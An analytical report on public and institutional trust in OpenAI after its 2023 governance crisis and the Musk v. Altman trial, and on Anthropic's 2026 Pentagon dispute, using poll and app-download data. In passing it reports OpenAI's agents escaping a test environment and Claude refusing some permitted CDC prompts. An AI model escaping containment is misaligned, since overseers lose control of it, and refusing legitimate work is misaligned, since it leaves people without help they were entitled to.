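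The investigation is good evidence that many people who worked closely with Altman distrusted him, and that some of them had said so in writing long before it was published. It is weaker evidence for any particular account of a private conversation. In 2026 some of the people involved in the events of November 2023 also testified under oath, and their testimony is a better way to test those accounts than more anonymous interviews would be.

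### Who reacts to the reporting

No published survey seems to have measured how many people read any of these three investigations, or asked the same people about the company before and after. Even a powerful story would be hard to detect in national polls. Suppose that 2% of American adults, or about 5 million people, read an article and that net trust in the company falls by 50 points among them. The national figure would change by

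$$0.02\times(-50)=-1\ \text{point}$$

A change that small would be lost in the margin of error of a poll like Gallup's.

The available trends show no obvious public reaction. Americans' net trust in AI brands kept rising for about two months after the Reuters report, and OpenAI kept gaining business customers after the New Yorker article. Meta AI lost trust in the year to April 2026, but so did xAI, and both had other bad publicity. Many Americans still had no opinion of Altman despite years of coverage. There could still have been a smaller effect.

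Companies reacted much faster. Meta deleted its rules about children because a reporter asked about them, before the story was published. OpenAI changed its exit terms within days of Vox's first story. Its current and former employees were a small audience, but the terms affected them directly, and OpenAI depended on its employees to build its models.

Officials responded too. Grassley's office cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for his bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Vox's reporting had provided the best-known example, though the concern had other sources too. The New Yorker article is harder to connect to any official action. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses whether the fraud, safety and national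 security concerns the article raised would be enough to change OpenAI's course. A prosecutor or regulator would need evidence of a specific violation, not just a pattern of alleged evasiveness.

Leaks may therefore do more to make companies trustworthy than to change how much the public trusts them. The changes that leaks prompt can also be limited. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses in 2024, but employees who feared that unreleased models were unsafe still spoke to Axios anonymously in November 2026.

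### Whether one person's character is the wrong subject

Critics argue that this kind of coverage makes an industry-wide problem look like a problem with one man. Noice's *Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz on Sam Altman’s Trust Problem*, a podcast listing, raises the questions of whether anyone should be trusted with so much power and what oversight would be needed if the real problem is structural. If OpenAI replaced Altman tomorrow, his successor would face the same rivals and need the same enormous sums from investors. Farrow himself said there was a fair case that AI companies were in a race to the bottom on safety. A reader who concludes only that OpenAI needs a more honest chief executive would miss these pressures on the whole industry.

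The stories about written rules also led to clearer results. Once Vox had published the exit terms and Reuters had asked about the chatbot standards, each company knew which sentences to delete. A chief executive's reputation for evasiveness has no such direct remedy, and people will disagree about what would count as fixing it.

But character and structure are hard to separate. Directors, auditors and regulators mostly learn what a developer is doing from its executives. If an executive misleads them, they can have all the legal power they need and still use it badly. So the evidence about Altman matters even to someone who cares only about rules, because it suggests which rules are needed. For instance, a board might require safety staff to send it test results directly, so that it need not rely on the chief executive's summary.

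In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI researcher Marcus uses the investigation to argue for outside review. He asks whether readers would want Altman to decide alone to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. Marcus expects them to say no because of what the investigation alleges. But people who think Altman is completely honest could also say no, since an honest chief executive can still misjudge a danger or give in to commercial pressure.

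## Judging the damage from a governance crisis: OpenAI since 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. This was a governance crisis, a public breakdown in the control of a company. Safety researchers left in 2024, the company restructured in 2025, and former colleagues questioned Altman's honesty under oath in 2026. Some people close to the company clearly lost confidence in it, but surveys do not show that the public did, partly because pollsters did not ask the right question at the right time.

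### How to tell whether an event changed trust

A poll taken after a scandal cannot show by itself that trust fell, because people may have felt the same way before. An analyst needs a reading from before the event and one from after it, using the same question and a similar sample. Readings for a comparison company at the same two times help to separate the event from whatever was happening to the whole industry. The estimated effect is then

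$$(\text{OpenAI}_{\text{after}}-\text{OpenAI}_{\text{before}})-(\text{comparison}_{\text{after}}-\text{comparison}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose that net trust in OpenAI fell from +12 to +6 while net trust in Google fell from +20 to +17. The event would seem to have lowered trust in OpenAI by 3 points, and something that affected both companies would account for the other 3.

This assumes that trust in the two companies would have moved together without the event. Microsoft would be a poor comparison for November 2023 because it took part in the crisis. A direct rival might gain when OpenAI suffers, which would make the damage look larger than it was. The analyst also has to check what else was in the news between the readings, and a longer gap will contain more of it.

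The estimate is also noisy because it combines four survey results. If each comes from a separate sample with a margin of error of *m*, the margin on the estimate is

$$\sqrt{m^2+m^2+m^2+m^2}=2m$$

With typical margins of error of 3 points, an event would have to move trust by more than 6 points to show up clearly. Asking the same people about both companies usually reduces the margin somewhat.

### Five days in November 2023

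The board of OpenAI's nonprofit then controlled the whole company, and its independent directors held no shares in the business. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

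Greg Brockman, who had lost his post as board chairman, quit in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Within two days the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday morning Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had hired Altman to lead a new AI research group, PR Daily's *The Daily Scoop* reported.

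By the end of that Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed their decision. The next day the board agreed to rehire him. On 29 November, Altman and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, confirmed in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Taylor had become chairman and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had joined the board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay.

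### The board's case and the case for Altman

The directors' duty was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity. They could not supervise Altman if they could not rely on what he told them, whether or not any product was dangerous yet. An internal memo the next morning blamed a "breakdown in communication" and not "malfeasance", according to a headline in The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. A board with few other sources of information could reasonably treat such a breakdown as a serious offence, even though it sounds minor.

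The employees mainly objected to how the directors had behaved. They called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to extracts in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They said the company's managers had worked around the clock to reach an agreement, while the directors had changed chief executives again within two days. The employees also had a practical argument, which was that if most of them moved to Microsoft, they would continue similar work at a company the nonprofit did not control, and the board would keep its authority but have nothing to use it on.

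Both sides could have been right, because the directors doubted Altman's integrity while the employees doubted the directors' competence. Someone who distrusted Altman could still have wanted him back if the alternative was the collapse of the company.

The letter is weak evidence that employees trusted Altman's honesty, even though 97% of them signed it. They had shares to protect. Microsoft was ready to hire them, so they risked much less than people who resign in protest usually do, and the letter said only that they "may choose to resign". As more people signed, anyone who had not would also have become conspicuous.

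Inferring trust from support can be misleading, as two of the people most involved show. Murati tried to bring Altman back, but in 2026 she testified that by autumn 2023 she had not always thought him honest. Sutskever soon said he regretted his part in the dismissal, but he later testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year. He may have regretted the consequences without changing his mind about Altman.

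### What the outside review settled

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

According to the summary published by OpenAI, the old board and Altman had lost trust in each other, and the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had also acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer its concerns.

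The criticism of the procedure seems fair, because Altman might have had a good explanation for some of what worried the directors, and they dismissed him before finding out. The directors might reply that a warning would have given him time to rally support, and he did rally it very quickly.

WilmerHale concluded that the board's original announcement had accurately described its reasons, which means the directors did believe that Altman had not been candid. Neither that conclusion nor the finding that his conduct did not require his removal establishes whether he had been candid. The summary did not describe any disputed statement by Altman, so readers could not judge for themselves.

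It also does not rule out a connection with safety. Some people later told The New Yorker that Altman had misled directors about safety testing. A board could lose trust in a chief executive over that without believing the product was unsafe.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. That does not make them biased, and neither had taken part in the dismissal. But a finding that Altman should go would have reopened the crisis they had joined to end. This was another reason to publish the full report, with names removed where necessary.

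Along with the summary, OpenAI announced three more directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes were useful, but the company did not promise to drop the gag clauses from its exit paperwork until May, after Vox exposed them. For two months, then, it was inviting employees to report problems while still silencing many of those who left.

### What the AI Policy Institute asked

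The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, questioned 1,238 registered voters on 29 and 30 November 2023, just as Altman formally returned. AIPI's *New Poll* reports that 59% thought "the leadership chaos at OpenAI increases the need for government regulation of AI" and 13% thought it reduced the need. The quotation is AIPI's summary of the question, and the questionnaire's wording may have differed.

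AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, said the public did not think it appropriate to trust AI developers to make sure AI is safe. That may well have been true, but the results AIPI announced included no measure of trust in OpenAI. People who already wanted regulation could easily answer that the crisis had strengthened the case for it without having changed their minds about the company.

AIPI polled voters again on 18 May 2024, surveying 1,089 registered voters. OpenAI had just released a new model, GPT-4o, and disbanded its Superalignment team, which it had promised 20% of its computing power. AIPI showed respondents videos of the model and told them that safety researchers had left. It also told them of Jan Leike's complaint that his team had lacked resources and that OpenAI had put new products first.

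AIPI's *Poll* found that "52% of Americans hold an unfavorable opinion of OpenAI" after seeing the videos and learning that the team had gone. When AIPI asked how the departures affected their view of OpenAI, 47% of respondents said they saw it "less favorably", 44% said the departures made no difference and 9% said their view improved.

Neither poll shows a fall in trust, whether after the crisis or after the departures. AIPI reported no earlier answer to the question about favourable and unfavourable views, so nobody can say whether 52% was higher or lower than before. The 47% comes from an informed question, so it measures a reaction to the news, and AIPI did not ask later whether that reaction had lasted.

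AIPI contrasted OpenAI's 52% unfavourable rating with favourable ratings of 54% for Microsoft and 61% for Google. At most 48% could have viewed OpenAI favourably, so it came last of the three. But respondents had just received bad news about OpenAI and, as far as AIPI's account goes, none about the other two. The poll also had a margin of error of 5.2 points, so the true unfavourable share could have been a little under half.

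AIPI could have measured the effect of the videos and the news by withholding them from a random half of the respondents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between the shares with an unfavourable view, when both are near 50%, each half needs about

$$n\approx\frac{16\times0.5\times0.5}{\delta^2}=\frac{4}{\delta^2}$$

people. Splitting AIPI's sample would have given about 545 in each half, enough to detect a difference of roughly 9 points, or more like 15 after allowing for the weighting implied by its margin of error. Detecting 5 points would have taken at least 1,600 in each half.

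In the May poll, 59% also said the events at OpenAI strengthened the case for regulating AI companies, the same share as in November. The November poll was about a boardroom fight, and the May poll was about the closure of a safety team. The match could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if both questions mostly measured existing support for regulation.

### Whether OpenAI's reputation fell

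The Harris Poll's yearly rankings come closer to a consistent measure. Harris asks Americans to rate companies they know on several aspects of reputation and combines the answers into a score out of 100. OpenAI scored 71.8 in 2024 and ranked 68th of 100 companies, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia*. Microsoft scored 77.5 and Meta 59.6. On the scale published by The Harris Poll (2023), a score of 70 to 74 counts as "good". People gave these ratings between 6 and 18 March (Axios, 2024), about four months after the crisis and two months before the safety team closed.

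Two Axios stories disagree on whether OpenAI's score of 71.8 was a drop. *X vs. Nvidia* says that OpenAI debuted on the list in 2024, so it would have had no earlier score. But *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) says that its score fell 5.8 points from the year before, and mentions the boardroom battle right after reporting the drop.

The debut seems more likely. Harris scores a company only if enough people name it when asked which companies have the best or worst reputations, and ChatGPT was only a few months old when Harris ran its 2023 survey. The Harris Poll's (2023) overview of that year's results named the cryptocurrency firm FTX and Bitcoin as newcomers and did not mention OpenAI. A 5.8-point fall would also imply a 2023 score of 77.6, the same as the 2024 score of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Somebody may have subtracted one company's score from the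 other's, but this is only a guess.

If OpenAI was new to the list in 2024, Harris has no reading from before the crisis. The crisis may even have helped get OpenAI onto it, since people chose the companies in January 2024, two months after OpenAI made headlines around the world. If the fall was real, it happened over a full year in which ByteDance, Meta and X also fell.

OpenAI ranked 68th again in 2026, according to Axios (2026). This suggests its reputation did not collapse between the two surveys, although a rank also depends on which other companies are on the list and how they do. The rank also doesn't show the widening gap between Republicans and Democrats.

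Harris had also changed its method by then. Axios (2026) reported that the pollster cut its nine dimensions of reputation to seven, removing "values" and "good causes" among others. Harris said that scores under the new method differed by an average of only 0.1 points, but the difference for any one company could be larger. That is plausible for OpenAI, because its move away from its charitable origins would probably have affected its ratings for values and good causes more than most of its other ratings.

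### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI took its present legal form in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, had a say because they oversee charities' assets. They allowed the restructuring on conditions that included the Foundation's veto over new models and a rule that the directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security.

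These conditions suggest that the two officials were unwilling to rely on OpenAI's good intentions alone. But the new powers could fail as the old ones did. In 2023 the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last once the staff and Microsoft opposed it. Vetoing one model might be easier, because directors would not have to remove a popular chief executive, though staff and investors could still put heavy pressure on them.

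According to The Washington Times (2026), public feeling towards OpenAI soured partly because of its turn towards profit, but the article gives no measurements from before and after that turn. Morning Consult's tracking is the closest available test, because it asked the same question about ten AI brands in April 2025 and April 2026, six months before and after the restructuring. Laughlin reported that net trust in OpenAI fell by 2.2 points over that year.

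| Comparison | Change in its net trust | OpenAI's change minus this change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | −8.2 |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | −3.6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Average of the other nine brands | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | +2.8 |
| xAI | −5.5 | +3.3 |

OpenAI lost 8 points relative to Gemini but gained 3 relative to xAI, so a critic and a defender could each cite the data accurately. The fairest simple comparison is with the average of the other nine, because it depends less on one company's good or bad year. OpenAI lost less than 1 point relative to that average.

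Even the drop of 2.2 points could be due to chance. In spring 2026, 32% of Americans trusted OpenAI and 23% distrusted it. Morning Consult surveys at most 5,000 people per brand in a month. With that many at both times, and assuming a similar split in 2025, the margin of error on the change in net trust would be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times(0.32+0.23-0.09^2)}{5{,}000}}\approx0.029$$

or 2.9 points, and weighting would make it larger.

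Average trust in the ten brands peaked in the month OpenAI completed the restructuring, but this is weak evidence that the two are connected. A change in OpenAI's legal form should have reduced trust in OpenAI much more than trust in its competitors, and there is no sign that it did. The layoffs and chatbot incidents of late 2025 concerned far more people than the terms of OpenAI's charter did.

### Musk v. Altman

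Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of betraying a promise to keep it a nonprofit and of enriching themselves. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had known this, had wanted control himself and was trying to help his own company, xAI. Musk asked the court to end the for-profit structure, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity.

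The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Much of it concerned Altman's honesty. Musk's lawyer cited comments from eight witnesses, including Musk, that Altman had misled or lied to people, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

| Witness | Testimony about Altman | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | Asked whether by autumn 2023 she thought him honest: "Not always" | A general judgement; she later founded a rival company |
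| Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist and director | He had collected examples of Altman's failings as a leader for over a year | Not every failing is a lie; he also founded a rival |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former directors | There had been concerns about his truthfulness | They were defending their own decision to dismiss him |
| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI official | Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings | He works for OpenAI and could speak only about his own experience |
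| Bret Taylor, chairman | Altman had been open about his conflicts of interest | He joined the board after the dismissal |

The favourable testimony and the criticism could both be true. Altman could have been honest with Achiam and dishonest with Murati, and the central complaint in The New Yorker's investigation was that he told different people different things. Taylor's evidence covers a later period, when Altman had good reason to be especially careful with his board.

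Testimony under oath deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation, because witnesses can face punishment for lying and the other side's lawyers can question them. The testimony also came with documents from the time, including a September 2022 memo in which Murati told Altman that "constant panic" about projects and people was creating "chaos and churn". She wrote it long before the crisis or her departure gave her a position to defend. But she was complaining about disorganised management, not dishonesty, and people who heard about "unflattering evidence" may have confused the two.

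Altman testified on 12 May, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Almost anyone in his position would have said the same, so the statement is weak evidence of his honesty. His answers on particular conflicts of interest are more useful because others can check them. Documents at the trial showed that he had billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI. He said that he generally stayed out of decisions where he might have a conflict. OpenAI could support this claim by releasing the minutes of the relevant meetings.

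On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

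The verdict is therefore no reason to think Altman more or less honest. OpenAI could win on the time limit even if every juror thought he was a liar, although Musk's lawyer had told them that it "cannot win" if they did not believe him. A verdict on the merits would not have fully settled the question of his honesty either, because the court would have had to decide whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust and broken it, not whether Altman could generally be relied on.

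### Which groups lost confidence

The old board lost confidence in Altman in 2023, and two of its members still defended that judgement in court in 2026. D'Angelo's position is harder to interpret, because he was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman and was still on the board when it unanimously endorsed Altman in March 2024. He may have learned something reassuring from the review, or decided that another dismissal would do more harm than good.

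Most employees wanted Altman back, and he told them on 29 November that OpenAI had not lost "a single employee". Less than six months later, Sutskever and Leike had resigned, along with other safety researchers. Some of the people whose work was most relevant to OpenAI's stewardship had lost confidence in the company. But Leike complained about resources and priorities, so the boardroom fight may not have been why he left.

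Some business customers were worried, at least briefly. Startup Snapshot's *How Open is OpenAI?* (2023) surveyed 166 founders, investors and others in the technology industry between 20 and 23 November 2023. Of these, 54% saw more risk in using OpenAI's products than before, though most of them thought the risk had grown only slightly. Among founders, 35% felt at least some uncertainty about using its technology in their companies. The respondents came from the researchers' own network, and the 35% represents only about 25 people.

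They also worried mostly about whether OpenAI would remain a dependable supplier, which is a matter of competence more than honesty. Altman claimed that the company had not lost a single customer. Even if that was true, a firm that had built its product on OpenAI's models could hardly have replaced them in twelve days. About half of the people surveyed expected the affair to slow OpenAI's success, and SiliconANGLE's *The OpenAI meltdown* (2023) argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had put their lead at risk. But OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial.

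Investors showed no lasting loss of confidence in the business. In 2023 they joined the employees in trying to force out the board, and they later paid far higher prices for their stakes. After the trial, the lawyer James Rubinowitz told Reuters that institutional investors would judge Altman's credibility for themselves before buying shares. OpenAI has since put off going public, so there has been no public share price from which to gauge their judgment.

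Republican lawmakers also began examining Altman's personal investments after the Wall Street Journal reported that he had wanted OpenAI to back companies in which he held a stake, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman under scrutiny amid trial, IPO plans*. The inquiry is a reason to look for better evidence, but it does not show that he did anything wrong.

No pollster seems to have published a survey that asked the general public the same question about trust in OpenAI just before and just after the dismissal. Many Americans still had no opinion of the company in 2026, so a large effect on the whole population seems unlikely. But a serious loss of trust among the minority who followed the news could have gone unnoticed.

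The trial's effect is just as hard to assess. Morning Consult's figures end in April 2026, as the trial was starting. Axios published the 2026 Harris rankings the day after the verdict, but Harris had finished collecting the ratings by 3 March, so they could not reflect any of the testimony.

ChatGPT was popular in Britain after the trial. Among people who knew the brand, YouGov's *As OpenAI reportedly prepares an IPO* gave it a score of +10.7 for general impressions, against an average of −3.6 for AI brands. On the measure YouGov uses for consumer trust, ChatGPT scored −36.7, only about 3 points better than the average. British consumers seem to like ChatGPT much more than they trust it, but YouGov gave no earlier scores, so this gap may have nothing to do with the trial.

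Harris's next survey, due in early 2027, could let analysts compare scores from before and after the trial. If the method stays the same, they can check whether OpenAI's score fell further than Google's or Anthropic's. They will still have to account for a year of other news, including the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in the summer, which may have worried people more than anything they heard about Altman in court.

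## Judging the effect of a public stand: Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026 the US Defense Department threatened to punish Anthropic unless it let the military use its Claude models without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Within days Claude was the top free app in Apple's US App Store, and Digiday suggested that the $200 million contract Anthropic had given up might prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years. Many people noticed the refusal and approved of it, but it is much less clear that they came to trust Anthropic more, or that they should have.

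### The dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed evidence. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control.

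Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department argued that the government, not a company, decides how the military fights, and that the law already limits what it may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. No commander would want to depend on that during an attack. The department also pointed out that in 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix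 the problem.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the two purposes. If so, the conditions would hardly have restricted the military for the time being, and the main dispute was over who had the final say.

On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also threatened to do the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

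The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed on with the department "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI is a rival, and readers would need the text of the contract to assess his claim.

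### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, and by the end of September it had won in one and lost in the other. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She found that the company could not change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, which officials had earlier suggested it might do. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

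In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. It also rejected the claim of retaliation. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two conditions were wise, so neither ruling is a verdict on the company's stewardship.

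As a result, Anthropic remains shut out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. An appeal in the California case was also still open in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

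### What Anthropic stood to lose

A refusal is a costly signal if a company that did not care about the two conditions would have given in. Suppose that refusing costs the company its contract, worth *V*, and brings a wider loss *L* with probability *p*, but wins new business worth *G* from people who approve. A company interested only in money would refuse if

$$G>V+pL$$

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic later told the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If we take that as $2 billion, and suppose that Anthropic saw a one-in-four chance of the sanctions taking full effect and surviving in court, refusing had an expected cost of

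$$\$0.1\text{ billion}+0.25\times\$2\text{ billion}=\$0.6\text{ billion}$$

in the first year. At a chance of one in twenty the cost falls to $200 million. Nobody outside the company knows what odds it had in mind. Hegseth's threat was explicit, but he had combined it with a contradictory one, and Anthropic's lawyers may have told it that a judge would step in. Lin did so on 26 March, 27 days after the sanctions began.

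The relevant cost is the one Anthropic expected when it refused, not the one it ended up paying. The later record is still useful because it shows the danger was real. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in fear or confusion, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the estimate of billions came from Anthropic itself, which was suing for relief, and its revenue grew rapidly that spring.

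Revenue from new consumers could hardly have covered even the smaller figure. On 1 March, the best day for which Digiday gives figures, Claude had about 76,000 more American downloads than the day before. If all those people had paid $20 a month for a year, the total would have been about $18 million. The surge lasted longer than a day, but most people who download a chatbot never pay for it. To profit from refusing, Anthropic would have had to win over businesses, many of which were worried about being associated with the company.

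Other companies' behaviour also makes the refusal more informative. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If most developers accept the same terms, refusing them distinguishes Anthropic, though some developers may have obtained similar limits more quietly.

The refusal was therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic valued the two limits, or at least its reputation for having limits. It was weaker evidence of how well the limits would have protected anyone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms, so the public would have had to rely on the Pentagon to follow them.

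### Downloads and uninstalls

The most widely quoted evidence of public approval is a one-day rise of 69% in Claude's US downloads. The first two rows below are figures from the analytics firm Similarweb, as Digiday reported them, and the third is derived from them.

| 1 March 2026, United States | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 185,510 | 312,210 |
| Change from the day before | +69.19% | +3.67% |
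| Extra downloads | about 76,000 | about 11,000 |

ChatGPT still had far more new downloads than Claude on the day people were said to be leaving it, and its downloads also rose. The comparison is between a Saturday and a Sunday, and people may download apps at different rates on those days. ChatGPT's small rise suggests that this difference explains little of Claude's, but Gemini would have been a better comparison because OpenAI's deal was part of the news. The 69% could even understate the effect, since Amodei had already refused by Thursday and Saturday's downloads may already have been unusually high.

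Claude reached first place in Apple's chart of free apps that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT in second and Gemini in fourth. The dispute helped Claude rise, but the app was already growing before the dispute became prominent. It had been 131st on 30 January and spent most of February in the top 20, so most of the climb, counted in places, happened before the refusal. Its share of the American market among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from 1.5% to 4% in the period to February, and the share of users who abandoned it fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36%.

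Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% after OpenAI signed its deal, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Digiday does not give the comparison period or the number of uninstalls, which could still be small. If 0.05% of users normally removed the app each day, a 295% increase would bring the share to about 0.2%. Someone who deletes the app can also keep their account and use ChatGPT in a browser.

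A person who deleted ChatGPT and installed Claude that weekend was probably expressing an opinion about the companies. But others must have downloaded Claude out of curiosity, without approving of Anthropic, because the President had just attacked the company by name and most Americans knew nothing about it. To distinguish curiosity from trust, an analyst would need to know how many of the new users still used Claude in the summer, and why.

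Online conversation moved more against OpenAI than towards Anthropic. Pulsar, a firm that tracks posts about brands, scored how positive those about each company were.

| Pulsar score out of 100 | Before OpenAI's deal | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61.2 | 63.9 | +2.7 |
| OpenAI | 55.5 | 49.3 | −6.2 |
| Gap | 5.7 | 14.6 | +8.9 |

The gap before the deal was 5.7 points according to Digiday's own scores, not the 4 points it reports, so the gap widened by 8.9 points rather than 10.6. About 70% of the widening came from the fall in OpenAI's score. On this evidence, OpenAI's decision to sign changed the conversation more than Anthropic's decision not to, although the headline story was that Anthropic had won people over. The scores describe people who post about AI companies, who are not typical of the public.

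### Whose side people took

Two pollsters asked Americans about the dispute, one just before the refusal and one just after. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for ITIF on 25 February, the day before Amodei's public reply, so its results show what people thought of a threat to punish Anthropic but not how they reacted to the refusal. Only 12% had heard a lot about the dispute, while 56% had heard little or nothing.

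ITIF's memo gives the main result twice, with different numbers. Among people aware of the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. A list of key statistics puts the figures at 47% and 29%, with no mention of awareness, so they probably cover all adults. If they do, and if "aware" means the 44% who had heard more than a little, we can work out what everyone else thought:

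$$\frac{47-0.44\times50}{0.56}\approx45\%\ \text{overreach},\qquad\frac{29-0.44\times35}{0.56}\approx24\%\ \text{necessary}$$

People who had barely heard of the dispute leaned towards Anthropic by about 20 points, a slightly wider margin than among those who had followed it. They can only have been reacting to the wording of the question and their general views on government, surveillance and war.

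Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March, after the designation. It first told them that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thinks AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. On this informed question, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% with Hegseth and 21% were not sure. The phrase "to prevent misuse" may have helped Anthropic a little, but the result did not depend much on the company's name. When the pollster asked about an unnamed AI company that objected to certain military uses, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted a compromise and 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless.

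| | ITIF, people aware of the dispute: overreach / necessary | Change Research: with Anthropic / with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% / not given | 78% / 4% |
| Independents | not given | 60% / 17% |
| Republicans | 39% / 44% | 14% / 62% |
| Everyone surveyed | 50% / 35% | 47% / 31% |

Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines", but its own figures show Republicans siding with Hegseth by more than four to one. Before the President spoke, Republicans who knew of the dispute had been almost evenly divided. His attack may well have turned them against Anthropic, but the later poll also named Hegseth as one of the two sides and surveyed voters instead of all adults, and either difference could have affected the result. Voters from military families, who might have been expected to back the department, preferred Anthropic by 44% to 35%.

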